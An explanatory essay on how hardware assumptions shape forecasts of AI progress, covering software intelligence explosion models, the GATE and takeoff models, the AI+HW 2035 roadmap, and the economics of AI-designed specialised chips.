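Forecasts of AI progress often differ because they rest on different assumptions about chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* examines how far AI can improve its own software with a fixed amount of computing power, so its results exclude gains from better chips. This assumption is reasonable for a burst of progress that lasts months, because very few new chips could arrive in that time.

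Davidson's model simulates software research, hardware research and rising spending on AI training separately, according to a summary on the website of the funder Coefficient Giving. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives 88% a year as the rate that growth in computing per dollar could eventually reach, a doubling about every nine and a half months. Davidson gets this figure by multiplying faster growth in investment by the historical ratio of about five, and expects it to take many years to reach. If the ratio has fallen to two, the same growth in investment would give only about 34% a year.

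*GATE* lets users set the hardware efficiency limit and the returns to research, and it adds a cost for expanding computing capacity quickly. The limit they choose largely determines whether the model produces a temporary or a lasting rise in chip efficiency. With a low limit, *GATE* resembles the fixed-ceiling model, in which extra research brings forward the same end point, while a much higher limit leaves room for growth to continue.

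Forethought also describes scenarios that combine fast software progress with slow hardware progress. In one, AI software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows down, and progress through better chips and factories starts slowly afterwards. In another, the software burst is much larger, and AI becomes capable enough to shorten the delays in chipmaking. Hardware progress would then speed up because of very advanced AI, and today's layout tools and design agents would be of little help in predicting when that might begin.

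*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) is a roadmap whose authors include researchers from Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, and Azalia Mirhoseini, one of AlphaChip's creators. It sets a target, not a forecast, of making AI training and use 1,000 times as efficient in ten years, which means doubling efficiency every year. If chips continue to improve at 30% a year, they will contribute a factor of about 14, and models, software and better use of the hardware would have to supply the remaining factor of about 70. The roadmap calls for designing all these layers together. It also notes that AI changes over months while hardware changes over years, and proposes using AI throughout chip design to narrow the gap.

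### Many more specialised chips

Cheaper design could also help by making specialised chips worthwhile for smaller markets. Developing a new chip can cost over $100 million, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. Suppose a specialised chip would halve what users of some program spend on computing. At a development cost of $100 million, the chip pays off only if they would otherwise spend at least $200 million. If AI made design free but the company still had to buy $30 million of masks for the newest process, the break-even point would fall to $60 million. Masks for older processes are cheaper, so chips made with those processes could pay off in still smaller markets.

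The Stanford Emerging Technology Review also suggests ways to cut costs without AI. Companies could make it possible to change one part of a chip without redesigning the rest. The review also recommends an "app store–like model" in which others could add custom hardware to an existing platform.

Each program gets the large gain from moving from a general chip to a specialised one only once. Suppose programs that now lack their own chips account for 20% of all computing costs, and specialised chips cut the cost of running them by 90%. The total cost falls by 18%, so the world gets 1.22 times as much computing for the same money. If the new chips arrive over ten years, they add about 2 percentage points to annual growth during that decade and nothing afterwards.

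A larger jump could look like a lasting rise in growth. If specialisation eventually made all computing ten times cheaper, and the change took ten years, it would add 26% a year for that decade. The first five years of data would be hard to tell apart from a permanent acceleration.

Specialisation can also mean using existing hardware more fully. Running a language model has one phase limited mostly by arithmetic and another limited mostly by memory. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes how Nvidia now assigns the two phases to separate groups of chips, so that each group can suit its task. The chips do more useful work at the same peak speed. Such gains have a strict limit, because a chip that is busy 40% of the time can become at most 2.5 times as productive.

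Cheap design would raise long-run growth if useful new programs kept appearing and each soon got its own chip, or if every redesign led engineers to an idea that improved the next. Frequent redesign could also keep chips suited to AI models as the models change. A chip that suits this year's models may suit those of 2029 badly, but a company that can replace it cheaply every year keeps the advantage of a close fit. This raises the level of performance but not its growth rate, because every generation has roughly the same advantage over a general-purpose chip.
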